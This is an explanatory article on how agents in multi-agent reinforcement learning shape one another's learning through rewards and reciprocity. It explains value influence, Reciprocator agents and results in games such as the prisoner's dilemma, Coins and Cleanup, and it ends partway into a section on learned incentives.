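# Learning to shape other agents' behaviour through reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning

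## What does it mean to shape another agent through reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by reward. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once in the same environment. Each can affect what the others learn, because it can raise or lower the rewards they get for particular actions. *Shaping* means acting so as to change what another agent learns to do, for one's own benefit or for mutual benefit. Researchers usually call this "opponent shaping", although the "opponent" is often an agent worth cooperating with.

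An agent's *environment reward* is the reward it gets from the game itself. An *incentive* is an additional reward or penalty that one agent, the *giver*, gives to another, the *recipient*.

### How one agent learns from reward

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each available action a probability in every situation. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of its rewards. That sum is the *return*. Researchers usually discount it by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. At $\gamma = 0.96$, a reward 17 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

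The *Q-value* of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows its usual policy afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the average Q-value in that situation under the agent's usual policy. If an agent chooses with equal probability between actions with Q-values of 5 and 3, the average is 4, so the first action has an advantage of +1 and the second has an advantage of −1.

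Most of the agents in this field learn by *policy gradient*. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, perhaps a handful of probabilities, perhaps the weights of a neural network. The agent plays some episodes (an episode is one run of the game from start to finish), estimates which way to move $\theta$ so that its expected return $J$ goes up, and takes a small step that way:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

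The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Shaping relies on this, because anyone who can change the return that follows an action can change how often the learner takes that action later.

### Several agents, each with its own reward

The standard model for many agents is the *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game. At each step, every agent observes all or part of the environment's state and picks an action. The actions together determine the next state and the rewards. Each agent has its own reward function, so the same joint action can be good for one agent and bad for another.

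Separate rewards make the learning problem harder. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that an agent's expected return depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own, and that those policies change as the others learn. From each agent's perspective, the environment therefore changes, and the agent is partly responsible because its own actions are part of the experience from which the others learn.

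A *naive learner* ignores all this. It improves its own return and treats the others as a fixed part of the environment. For two agents with parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ and expected returns $V^1$ and $V^2$, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write the naive update of the first agent as

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

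where $\delta$ is the step size. The partner's parameters $\theta^2$ appear in the formula only as constants. The notion carries over unchanged to agents built on language models: the naive learners in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) see a description of the game and the last pair of moves, and adjust their parameters after each episode as if the other player were scenery.

A *learning-aware agent* takes into account that the other agents are learning and that its own behaviour affects what they learn. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) similarly describes an algorithm that assumes the other players are learners, rather than part of a stationary environment, and tries to influence how they learn.

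### The prisoner's dilemma and why naive learners fail at it

The smallest game in which this matters is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues use (the row player's first), it looks like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
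| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting gives 0 and cooperating gives −1. If the partner defects, defecting gives −2 and cooperating gives −3. Defecting is therefore better by 1 in either case. But if both players follow this reasoning, they get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating.

It helps to put the table into one line. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent cooperates and $q$ the probability that its partner does. The agent's expected payoff in a round is then

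$$-2 + 2q - p$$

So when an agent cooperates, it lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. A naive learner's payoff changes with $p$ at a rate of −1 for every value of $q$, so it lowers $p$ until it always defects. The larger term in its payoff, $2q$, doesn't affect this decision because the partner controls $q$ and the naive learner treats it as fixed. A shaping agent tries to influence $q$.

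Playing many rounds makes cooperation possible, because players can react to each other's moves. In the repeated game of Foerster and colleagues, a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This game has infinitely many equilibria, meaning pairs of policies where neither player gains by changing policy alone. In one equilibrium, both players always defect and earn −2 per round. In another, both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, and earn −1 per round. Over 50 training runs, naive learners averaged −1.98, close to the payoff for always defecting. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) also reports −1.98 for naive pairs.

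A game of this kind, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate, is a *social dilemma*. In longer games, "cooperate" and "defect" are whole policies rather than single moves, and researchers use a looser test. In *SocialJax*, a suite of such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) require that mutual cooperation earn more reward than either mutual defection or cooperating while others defect. They also require at least one of two temptations to defect, which are fear, where defecting earns more than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed, where it earns more when many do. The prisoner's dilemma has both.

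### The test games

Four other games recur in the experiments on shaping.

*Coins* is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that plays out over space and time. Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear at random. A player gets +1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. When both players pick up every coin they can, each coin gives +1 to the player who takes it and, half the time, −2 to the other, so their expected combined reward is zero.

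*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces a game called *Escape Room*, in which each agent can be at the start, at a lever or at a door. An agent that goes through the door receives +10 and ends the episode, but the door opens only if a set number of other agents pull the lever. Pulling the lever or going to a closed door gives an agent −1. The best possible total is 9 with two players, one of whom must pull, and 8 with three players, two of whom must pull. Each agent that pulls the lever still receives −1, so it has no reason to pull unless another agent rewards it for doing so. Agents trained by ordinary policy gradient stayed at the start or went to the closed door, and their combined return was negative.

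In *Cleanup*, agents get +1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a nearby river, and they stop growing when the waste passes a threshold. Any agent can clean the river, but it can't pick apples while it does, and the apples that grow as a result go to whoever is in the orchard. In the version that Guo and colleagues built, at least three agents have to clean before any apples grow. The dilemma is driven by greed, because once enough agents are cleaning, an agent earns more by picking apples than by joining them.

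The *public goods game* is the prisoner's dilemma for a group. Each of $N$ agents has an endowment $e$ and puts some amount $c_i$ of it into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor $\alpha$, larger than 1 and smaller than $N$, and splits the result equally, whoever contributed. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write agent $i$'s payoff as

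$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j} c_j$$

An agent gets back $\alpha/N$, which is less than 1, for each unit it contributes. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, give the usual setting as $N = 5$ agents, an endowment of 1 and a factor $\alpha$ of 3. An agent that contributes its unit gets back 0.6, so it is 0.4 worse off whatever the others do. Yet each agent ends up with 3 if all five contribute, compared with 1 if none does.

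Experimenters often add a second stage to this game in which agents can reward or punish one another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give seven language-model agents 20 tokens each to contribute, multiply the contributions by 1.6, and give each agent another 20 tokens for sanctions. A token spent on reward adds 1 to the recipient's payoff, and a token spent on punishment subtracts 3. If everyone contributes everything and nobody spends on sanctions, each agent finishes a round with 52 tokens, against 40 if nobody contributes. Agents give up their own tokens to sanction others, which creates a second dilemma, since each agent earns more if another does the enforcing.

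In the larger games, naive learning falls far short of the return agents could achieve. Guo and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm once with individual rewards and once with a common reward, in which every agent received the group's total. In Coins the return was 39 with individual rewards and 164 with the common one. In Cleanup it was 0 and 970. The best Cleanup result, about 1,780 (with a wide spread between runs), came from a mixture in which each agent counted each co-player's reward at half the weight of its own. They argue that the mixture did better because, under a fully common reward, an agent has trouble telling which of its own actions helped and can leave the work to others.

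If one designer controlled every agent, giving them all a common reward would align their incentives. Yang and colleagues reject this approach because self-interested parties may not adopt it and because central training scales badly to large populations. Each agent therefore keeps its own reward and has to rely on whatever influence it has over the others.

### Two channels of influence

An agent can also give reward directly, through a channel separate from the game's ordinary moves that lets a giver add to or subtract from a recipient's reward. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if the giver adds $\eta_C$ to the recipient's reward when it cooperates and $\eta_D$ when it defects, the slope changes from −1 to $\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$. When $\eta_C - \eta_D$ exceeds 1, a naive recipient learns to cooperate without knowing what the giver is trying to do.

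An agent can also shape another player through the game's ordinary actions, by helping it after behaviour the agent wants more of and hurting it after behaviour the agent wants less of. Tit-for-tat works like this. Against a tit-for-tat player, cooperating now lowers an agent's reward by 1 but brings the partner's cooperation in the next round, which is worth 2, or 1.92 after discounting at 0.96. Cooperation is therefore the more rewarding move, even though neither player has paid the other. In Coins, the equivalent is to take the partner's coins for a while after it has taken yours.

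Giving reward directly and influencing others through ordinary actions both have drawbacks. An agent that gives reward directly can still play the game as well as it can, because it influences others through a separate function. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes shaping more flexible and more stable. However, the game must let agents give each other rewards, and their method assumes that recipients cannot refuse them. Zhou and colleagues object to having to extend the game so that agents can change each other's rewards. Ordinary actions need no such extension, but they limit an agent's influence to what the game's moves allow, and a move that would teach its partner something may otherwise be a poor one. In Escape Room, ordinary actions allow very little influence because the episode ends when the winner goes through the door, so the winner has no later move in that episode with which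 to return the favour.

### What others want and how they will respond

Whichever channel it uses, a shaping agent needs some idea of the other agent. It might know two things that are easily confused: which outcomes give the other agent reward, and how much, and how that agent's behaviour will change after a reward, a penalty or some other effect on it. An estimate of that change in behaviour is a *response model*.

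Consider two recipients in Escape Room with identical rewards. Each loses 1 for pulling the lever, so each would come out ahead if a giver offered it a reward of 2 to pull. Suppose one recipient tries the lever often and updates its policy after every episode, while the other has almost stopped exploring. The first will receive the offered reward early and learn to pull the lever. The second will rarely try the lever and so rarely discover the reward, and the offer will fail. A giver that knows only what each recipient gains or loses couldn't predict this difference.

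The naive learning rule shows what a response model has to contain. Seen from agent 1, the next change in agent 2 is

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

with $\eta$ here standing for agent 2's step size. To compute it, agent 1 needs agent 2's returns $V^2$, which come from its wants. It needs the current policy $\theta^2$, which Foerster and colleagues estimate by finding the parameters that make agent 2's observed actions most probable. And it needs the learning rule itself, including the step size. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the older work on modelling, covers methods that predict another agent's next action and methods that represent its preferences. A perfect model of either kind would still leave the learning rule open.

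An agent does not strictly need to infer another agent's goals to predict how that agent will respond to rewards. It could instead record what the other agent did after earlier rewards and extrapolate from that.

### What a shaping agent has to do

An agent is in the Cleanup orchard when apples start to appear. Several others have been near the river. One of them cleared some waste, another fired its cleaning beam and missed, and a third was just passing through. To encourage whatever brought the apples, the agent in the orchard must first attribute the effect on its own return to particular actions of particular agents. If it rewarded the agent that missed, it would reinforce an action that didn't help.

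The giver then has to choose an incentive. Too small a reward won't make up for the apples the cleaner forgoes by staying at the river, and too large a reward uses up the giver's own gain. The giver also has to choose between a reward and a penalty, since penalizing idling might have the same effect as rewarding cleaning. The choice may also include the channel for delivering the incentive.

An agent that shapes another through reward also has to anticipate how the recipient will respond. Yang and colleagues stress that giving a reward lowers the giver's own return in the current episode, but changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often several episodes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates an action by what follows within the episode, so it counts the loss but not the benefit. Yang and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate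 incentive function that takes the recipient's learning into account. Harm avoidance, in which an agent only limits its own damage to others, doesn't require this forecast, but Zhou and colleagues note that such an agent can't influence others who keep defecting.

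## How does an agent work out which of another's actions to encourage or discourage?

Suppose the agent in the Cleanup orchard credited every agent near the river whenever its own reward rose. It would give an agent that missed the waste, or was only passing through, as much credit as the one that cleared it. These mistakes might average out over thousands of episodes, since apples appear more often after cleaning than after walking. But to shape the others' behaviour, the agent has to respond soon after a particular action, so it needs to judge whether that action helped.

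An agent can assess another agent's actions by estimating, for each agent separately, the return it could have expected if that agent had behaved as it normally does and everyone else had done exactly what they did.

### Comparing an action with the other agent's habit

Zhou and colleagues turn this question into a quantity called *value influence*, which is how much one agent's action changed another's expected return, compared with what the acting agent usually does. Let agent $i$ be the one that acts and agent $j$ the one that feels the effect:

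$$VI_{i|j}(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi^i(a'_i)\, Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}^{-i},a'_i)$$

The first term is agent $j$'s Q-value for the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, the actions all agents took at that step. The second term, the *counterfactual baseline*, is the average of agent $j$'s Q-value over the actions agent $i$ could have taken, weighted by how often agent $i$ takes each one, with the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ held fixed.

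The prisoner's dilemma makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose agent $j$ cooperates, and leave out later rounds. It gets −1 if its partner cooperates and −3 if its partner defects. If the partner cooperates half the time, the baseline is −2, so cooperating scores +1 and defecting scores −1. The scores change a lot with the partner's habits:

| Partner's usual rate of cooperation | Baseline | Influence when it cooperates | Influence when it defects |
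|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.98 | +1.98 | −0.02 |
| 50% | −2.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 99% | −1.02 | +0.02 | −1.98 |

If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, its score is $2(1-q)$ for cooperating and $-2q$ for defecting. The gap between the scores is always 2, which is how much more the agent gains when the partner cooperates than when it defects. The value of $q$ only determines how that 2 is split between credit for cooperating and blame for defecting. The scores average to zero for any $q$ when weighted by how often the partner takes each action.

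So value influence responds to departures from a partner's usual behaviour. A partner that cooperates 99% of the time benefits the agent far more than one that rarely does, yet it receives a signal of only 0.02 each time it cooperates. Likewise, a partner that nearly always defects gets almost no blame for defecting again. The weak signal for cooperation isn't obviously a mistake, because a partner that already cooperates has little left to learn. But something still has to keep it cooperating, and a signal of 0.02 may be too weak to do that.

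In games like Cleanup the effect of an action comes later, and value influence can register that too. It splits into a change in immediate reward and a change in what is likely to happen next:

$$VI_{i|j} = r_j(s,\mathbf{a}) - r_j(s,\mathbf{a}^{-i}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[p(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a}) - p(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a}^{-i})\big]\, V_j(s')$$

The terms with $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ are averages over agent $i$'s usual actions, and $V_j(s')$ is the return agent $j$ expects from the next state $s'$. Clearing waste doesn't change the orchard agent's reward at that step, but it makes a cleaner river more likely, and the orchard agent expects a higher return from a cleaner river. The agent that fired and missed didn't change the river, so it scores about zero, or slightly below if it usually hits.

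This depends on a good estimate of $Q_j$. The agent has to learn from experience what a cleaner river is worth, and it has little data on actions the other agent rarely takes.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced a counterfactual baseline for teams, before such baselines were used in shaping, to measure how much each member's own action contributed to the result. Value influence gives the same quantity when $i$ and $j$ are the same agent. Zhou and colleagues took the idea of measuring an action's effect on another agent's return from *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which used a similar measure to help cooperating agents explore. The 2019 measure averages over the influencing agent's situation as well as its action, and over whole trajectories. Zhou and colleagues needed a score for a single action, so they restricted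 the measure to one step.

### Changing what another agent does is not the same as helping it

A better-known reward for influence leaves out returns altogether. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pay an agent for changing what others do. The agent compares the probabilities of another's next action, given what it actually did, with the same probabilities averaged over everything it might have done instead. Its *social influence reward* is the distance between these two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

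$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\big]$$

Suppose an agent uses two moves equally often, and its partner cooperates 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second. Both moves shift the partner's behaviour equally far from its average cooperation rate of 50%, so the agent earns the same reward, about 0.37, for provoking defection as for eliciting cooperation.

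Jaques and colleagues wrote that an agent might influence another in a non-cooperative way, but this mostly didn't happen in their experiments. They trained agents on Cleanup and on Harvest, a game in which the group shares a stock of apples and can deplete it. In both games, agents with the influence reward collected more as a group than agents without it. They also exceeded the previous best results of 275 and 750, which came from agents that could see one another's rewards. In one Cleanup run, an influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so other agents could infer from its movement that there were apples outside their own field of view.

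That example suggests the reward worked because information about apples is useful and therefore changes behaviour. Jaques and colleagues also gave agents a separate channel for messages and applied the influence reward only to those messages. A listener trained on environment reward alone has no reason to act on a useless message, so a sender can gain influence only by being informative. Across 100 training conditions, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues add that this may depend on repeated interaction, where a sender that misleads its listeners loses its influence.

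The listener is protected because it can ignore the message. It has no such protection against ordinary moves, which can block its path or take a coin without its cooperation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise describes the reward as one for affecting others' actions, whether or not this benefits anyone.

Wang and colleagues came close to directly comparing the amount of influence with its value, though with cooperating agents and for the purpose of exploration. Their first measure is how much an agent changes what happens to another, and their second is how much that change is worth. They tested both in a maze with four rooms, where switches open three doors but only one of the rooms behind them contains a reward. After 7,400 training updates, the first measure was still similar for all three doors, while the second was highest for the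 switches that open the useful door. The second measure took longer to become useful because agents first had to learn what things were worth, and the first did better in tasks where every interaction led towards reward. That is rarely true in a social dilemma, so a shaping agent needs to know whether another's action was good or bad for it before it can respond in the right direction.

### Reciprocators keep a running balance

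An agent that knows another's action helped it must still decide how to respond. Zhou and colleagues built agents called *Reciprocators*, which use the game's ordinary moves to help agents that helped them and harm agents that harmed them.

A Reciprocator keeps an *influence balance* with each other agent. At every step it adds the other agent's influence on its own return and subtracts its own influence on the other's:

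$$B(t) = B(t-1) + \big[VI_{i|rc}(t) - VI_{rc|i}(t)\big]$$

Here $rc$ stands for the Reciprocator and $i$ for the other agent. A positive balance means the Reciprocator has received more than it has given. It then gets a *reciprocal reward* for its next action, equal to the balance times that action's influence on the other agent:

$$r^R(t) = B(t-1)\cdot VI_{rc|i}(t)$$

The product is positive when its two factors have the same sign, so the Reciprocator earns extra reward for helping an agent that has helped it and for hurting one that has hurt it. It adds the product to its environment reward and trains on the sum with an ordinary policy gradient method.

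Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma have been cooperating half the time, and the balance starts at zero. In the first round, the Reciprocator cooperates and its partner defects. The partner's influence is −1 and the Reciprocator's is +1, so the balance falls to −2. In the second round, defecting (influence −1) earns the Reciprocator a reciprocal reward of +2, while cooperating earns −2, so it defects. If the partner cooperates in that round, the balance changes by $1-(-1)=2$ and returns to zero after a single retaliation, much as under tit-for-tat.

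Because of the subtraction, punishing a partner moves the balance back towards zero. Without it, a single injury would leave the balance negative and the Reciprocator would keep earning reward for punishing. If the Reciprocator exploits a partner that has done nothing wrong, its own harmful influence pushes the balance above zero, so further harm reduces its reward.

A Reciprocator has no response model. It relies on its partner repeating actions that are followed by high return, and it arranges for high return to follow the actions that helped the Reciprocator. It also avoids the delay that Yang and colleagues stressed, because the reciprocal reward comes within the episode. That reward stands in for the later benefit of shaping, and the designer has to choose its weight. Zhou and colleagues used a weight of 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in Coins.

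A partner could manipulate a Reciprocator's baselines if they reflected its behaviour in only the latest episode. By defecting for an episode, the partner would make defection look normal, so its next defections would score about zero and a return to cooperation would look like a large favour. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the Reciprocator estimate baselines from a store of past experience and refresh them periodically. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, it kept five episodes and refreshed the baselines every ten; in Coins, it kept four and refreshed them after each episode. They argue that this makes exploitation harder, which seems right, although the experiments don't isolate the effect.

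### Results in the prisoner's dilemma and Coins

Zhou and colleagues paired Reciprocators with LOLA, M-FOS and M-MAML learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with both sides learning at once. LOLA shapes a partner by predicting its next learning step. M-FOS learns how to shape from many complete training runs against a partner, and M-MAML looks ahead over both players' updates to find good starting parameters.

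| Partner | Reciprocator's reward | Partner's reward | Naive learner's reward against the same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 |
| M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.13 | −1.28 |
| M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 |

When a Reciprocator replaces one of two naive learners, the pair goes from almost constant defection to almost constant cooperation, and the naive learner gains nearly as much as the Reciprocator. Only M-FOS scored higher than a Reciprocator when playing against it, and by only 0.08. Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored −0.65 and its partner scored −1.88. This is *extortion*, in which one agent shapes another into cooperating while keeping most of the gain for itself. Retaliating against harm seems to protect the Reciprocator from most of this extortion.

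These figures come from a version of the game in which agents compute expected returns exactly from a formula instead of learning from noisy samples. Coins is the harder test. Zhou and colleagues trained a Reciprocator in Coins alongside a naive learner that used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The naive learner came to favour coins of its own colour, and both players earned positive reward. The total number of coins it collected stayed close to the maximum, so its preference had changed, not just its opportunities to collect coins. M-FOS instead used its head start in training to reach coins before the naive learner could, and the naive learner collected far fewer coins of either colour.

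Two Reciprocators playing Coins together earned about 8 each per 32 steps. Foerster and colleagues had reported about 2 for LOLA when it had to estimate its partner's policy from observed behaviour. The gap is large, but the two figures come from different papers. Zhou and colleagues did not run LOLA or M-FOS against a Reciprocator in Coins, because the Reciprocator's learning rule violates LOLA's assumptions and the training runs that M-FOS needs would have taken too much computation. The evidence that Reciprocators resist exploitation by other shapers therefore comes only from the prisoner's dilemma.

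### Why cooperation comes and goes

When Zhou and colleagues had agents learn the prisoner's dilemma from sampled play, the Reciprocator shaped the naive learner, but its own rate of cooperation went up and down. They attribute this to the fading signal. At first the naive learner's behaviour varies, its influence is large, and the Reciprocator learns to reciprocate. Once the naive learner settles into cooperating, its actions become predictable and their measured influence falls towards zero. The Reciprocator then learns mainly from environment reward, which favours defection, so it starts to exploit its partner. This makes its reciprocal reward negative, while the naive learner begins to defect again and becomes less predictable. The naive learner's influence then rises again, and cooperation resumes.

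The numbers in the earlier table fit this account. However often the Reciprocator usually cooperates, its two actions differ by 2 in their influence on the partner. With a weight of 5, a balance of $B$ means cooperating earns $10B$ more reciprocal reward than defecting, but it loses 1 in environment reward, so the balance must exceed 0.1 for cooperating to give the higher total. A partner that cooperates half the time adds 1 to the balance each time it cooperates. A partner that cooperates 99% of the time adds only 0.02, so it would need six such rounds to exceed 0.1, even if the Reciprocator's own influence subtracted nothing.

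Zhou and colleagues see some benefit in this, because the reciprocal reward shrinks when the partner has stopped changing and there is less to gain by shaping it. They also accept that handpicked weights can balance shaping and immediate gain poorly, and propose tuning the weights during training. A larger weight would lower the threshold, but a signal that goes to zero would still eventually fall below it under any fixed weight.

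### Using cooperation as the baseline

The fading happens because the agent compares a partner's actions with that partner's own habits. The agent could instead compare them with what a cooperative player would do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner would then score −2 each time it defected, however often it had defected before, and zero each time it cooperated.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, had already built an agent this way, and the Reciprocator's balance is partly based on it. Their agent first learns a selfish policy, and a cooperative policy for both players that maximises the sum of their rewards. During play it keeps a running total, the "debit", of what its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy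 for long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperating.

In Coins, two such agents earned 63 points each per game, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish agents. A partner earned 33 more points by cooperating with such an agent than by grabbing every coin.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried an agent that judged its partner's moves without regard to their consequences, and switched permanently to selfish play at the first move that differed from the cooperative policy. A pair of these agents earned 2 each, no better than selfish agents. An agent can take many routes to its own coin, but this version treated every unexpected step as a defection. The result is good evidence for judging an action by its effect on reward.

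A cooperative baseline requires a definition of cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it as maximising the joint reward, which they consider natural in symmetric games but less so where players could reasonably disagree over how to split the gains. Their agent also needs access to both players' rewards during training.

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees only its own rewards. It estimates an outcome's value to its partner by swapping the two players' actions in its own Q-function. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own value, and a hostile policy by subtracting it. To judge the partner, the agent takes the value it would expect if the partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy, and subtracts the value of what the partner actually did. It adds up the shortfalls,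 and when the total passes a threshold, it plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps.

Morri and colleagues tested it against a PPO learner in a prisoner's dilemma where the best combined reward per round is 6. Two PPO learners got a combined 2. The PPO learner exploited an agent that used only the cooperative policy, getting 3.7 to the agent's 0.7. With switching, the pair reached 5.99, even when the agent was still learning its two policies during play. Switching lost its advantage in a two-player version of Cleanup. The combined reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the purely cooperative one, with wide variation between runs. Players have to coordinate cleaning and picking in Cleanup, and an agent can't clean while it is being punished.

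When there is no obvious standard for judging another's actions, an agent might learn one. Tang and colleagues train a module to detect defection and how severe it is, using the game's reward as a guide.

### What the agent has to see

Zhou and colleagues assume that every agent sees the full state, everyone's actions and everyone's rewards. A Reciprocator needs its own rewards and its partner's actions to measure what the partner did to it, but it also needs the partner's rewards, or some substitute for them, to measure what it does to the partner. Agents with different owners might well observe each other's actions, but it's much harder to see why they would reveal their rewards.

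Morri and colleagues' swap of places is one substitute, and it works if the two players have the same actions and the game has the same logic for both. The payoffs can differ. The method reached the best outcome in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gave one player 3 and the other 7.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, relied on symmetry earlier and more heavily. Their reciprocating agent learns to score another agent's actions for "niceness", meaning how much they raise or lower its own expected return. It then scores its own actions the same way, assuming that the kinds of action that help it also help the other agent, and receives a penalty when its recent niceness differs from the other's. This let it reciprocate without seeing other agents' rewards, including in five-player versions of Cleanup and Harvest,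 where selfish learners became more cooperative alongside reciprocating ones. When Eccles and colleagues removed the reciprocating agents and continued training, the selfish learners returned to free-riding.

When the reciprocating agent took actions that the other agent rarely took, the niceness estimates for those actions were uninformative. The researchers added a penalty for straying too far from the other agent's policy. This keeps the reciprocating agent to actions whose niceness it can estimate, but also limits how it can respond.

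Effects that pass through third parties are even harder to trace. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) study a game in which one agent at a time can give up some of its own reward to benefit another. The recipient then publishes a rating of the donor, which later donors see before deciding how much to give. Generosity benefits the donor only through the opinions and later choices of other agents. Lin and colleagues call tracing such effects the *influence attribution problem*. They pose it for an agent's own actions, but an agent trying to work out which of the others had helped it would face the same problem.

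The learner models how each of the other agents gives and rates, using only public observations. It then differentiates through these models to compute how a slightly larger gift now would change ratings and later gifts. It reached 99% of the reward available under full cooperation. In every setting that required telling partners apart, four standard methods that learn from sampled returns ended up acting the same way regardless of a partner's reputation. The other agents in this experiment followed fixed rules, though. If they were also learning, the models would go out of date as the agent used them.

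### Does the added reward change the game?

With a reciprocal reward added, a Reciprocator no longer maximises only its reward from the game. Arguably, this removes the dilemma rather than solving it, because agents that get extra reward for returning kindness are playing a different and easier game. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection for the case of two Reciprocators. They reply that the reciprocal reward encourages shaping, which may take the form of cooperation, but doesn't reward cooperation directly.

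The reply has some merit, since the same reward also rewards a Reciprocator for punishing. Pairings of a Reciprocator with a naive learner answer the objection better, because the naive learner receives no extra reward and still learns to cooperate. The Reciprocator also does well when scored on environment reward alone. Against a naive learner it got −1.03, where a second naive learner would have got −1.98, so an owner who cared only about the game's payoffs would have good reason to choose the Reciprocator. The objection still applies when two Reciprocators play each other. Their cooperation shows that two agents built to reciprocate will cooperate, which is a weaker result than cooperation between agents trained only on the game's reward.

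Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, arrive at a similar product without adding a reward by hand. They assume that the other agent learns to maximise its own return, and that it chooses actions with higher Q-values exponentially more often. An agent's policy then affects its own return by an extra route, through the Q-values of the other agent. Working out the gradient of the agent's return under these assumptions, with some approximations, leads them to replace the agent's usual advantage with

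$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

where $A^1$ is the agent's own advantage, $A^2$ is the other agent's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the other agent responds to its Q-values. The sum plays the part of the influence balance. If things have gone well for the agent so far, it becomes more likely to take actions that benefit the other agent, and if they have gone badly, less likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way ended up close to tit-for-tat.

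Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term is zero at any equilibrium, so their method doesn't push agents away from one. This partly addresses the concern about changing the game. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the extra term wouldn't help two agents already defecting in this way to stop.

Duque and colleagues' formula still needs the other agent's rewards to compute $A^2$. Unlike the counterfactual baseline, it also doesn't separate the other agent's effect from the agent's own, because $A^1$ measures how well the agent did from everybody's actions together. Take two players who each cooperate half the time and so expect −1.5 in a round. If the agent defects and its partner cooperates, the agent gets 0, an advantage of +1.5. The partner's cooperation accounts for 1 of that, and the other 0.5 is the agent's own gain from defecting. Duque and colleagues'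 agent counts the whole 1.5 as a reason to benefit its partner, whereas a Reciprocator would credit the partner with 1.

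## How can an agent learn what to pay when the effect comes only later?

A Reciprocator receives reward within the episode for reciprocating, because a designer added that reward by hand. An agent that can pay others but receives only environment reward has to learn for itself that paying is worthwhile, and with ordinary reinforcement learning it tends to learn the opposite.

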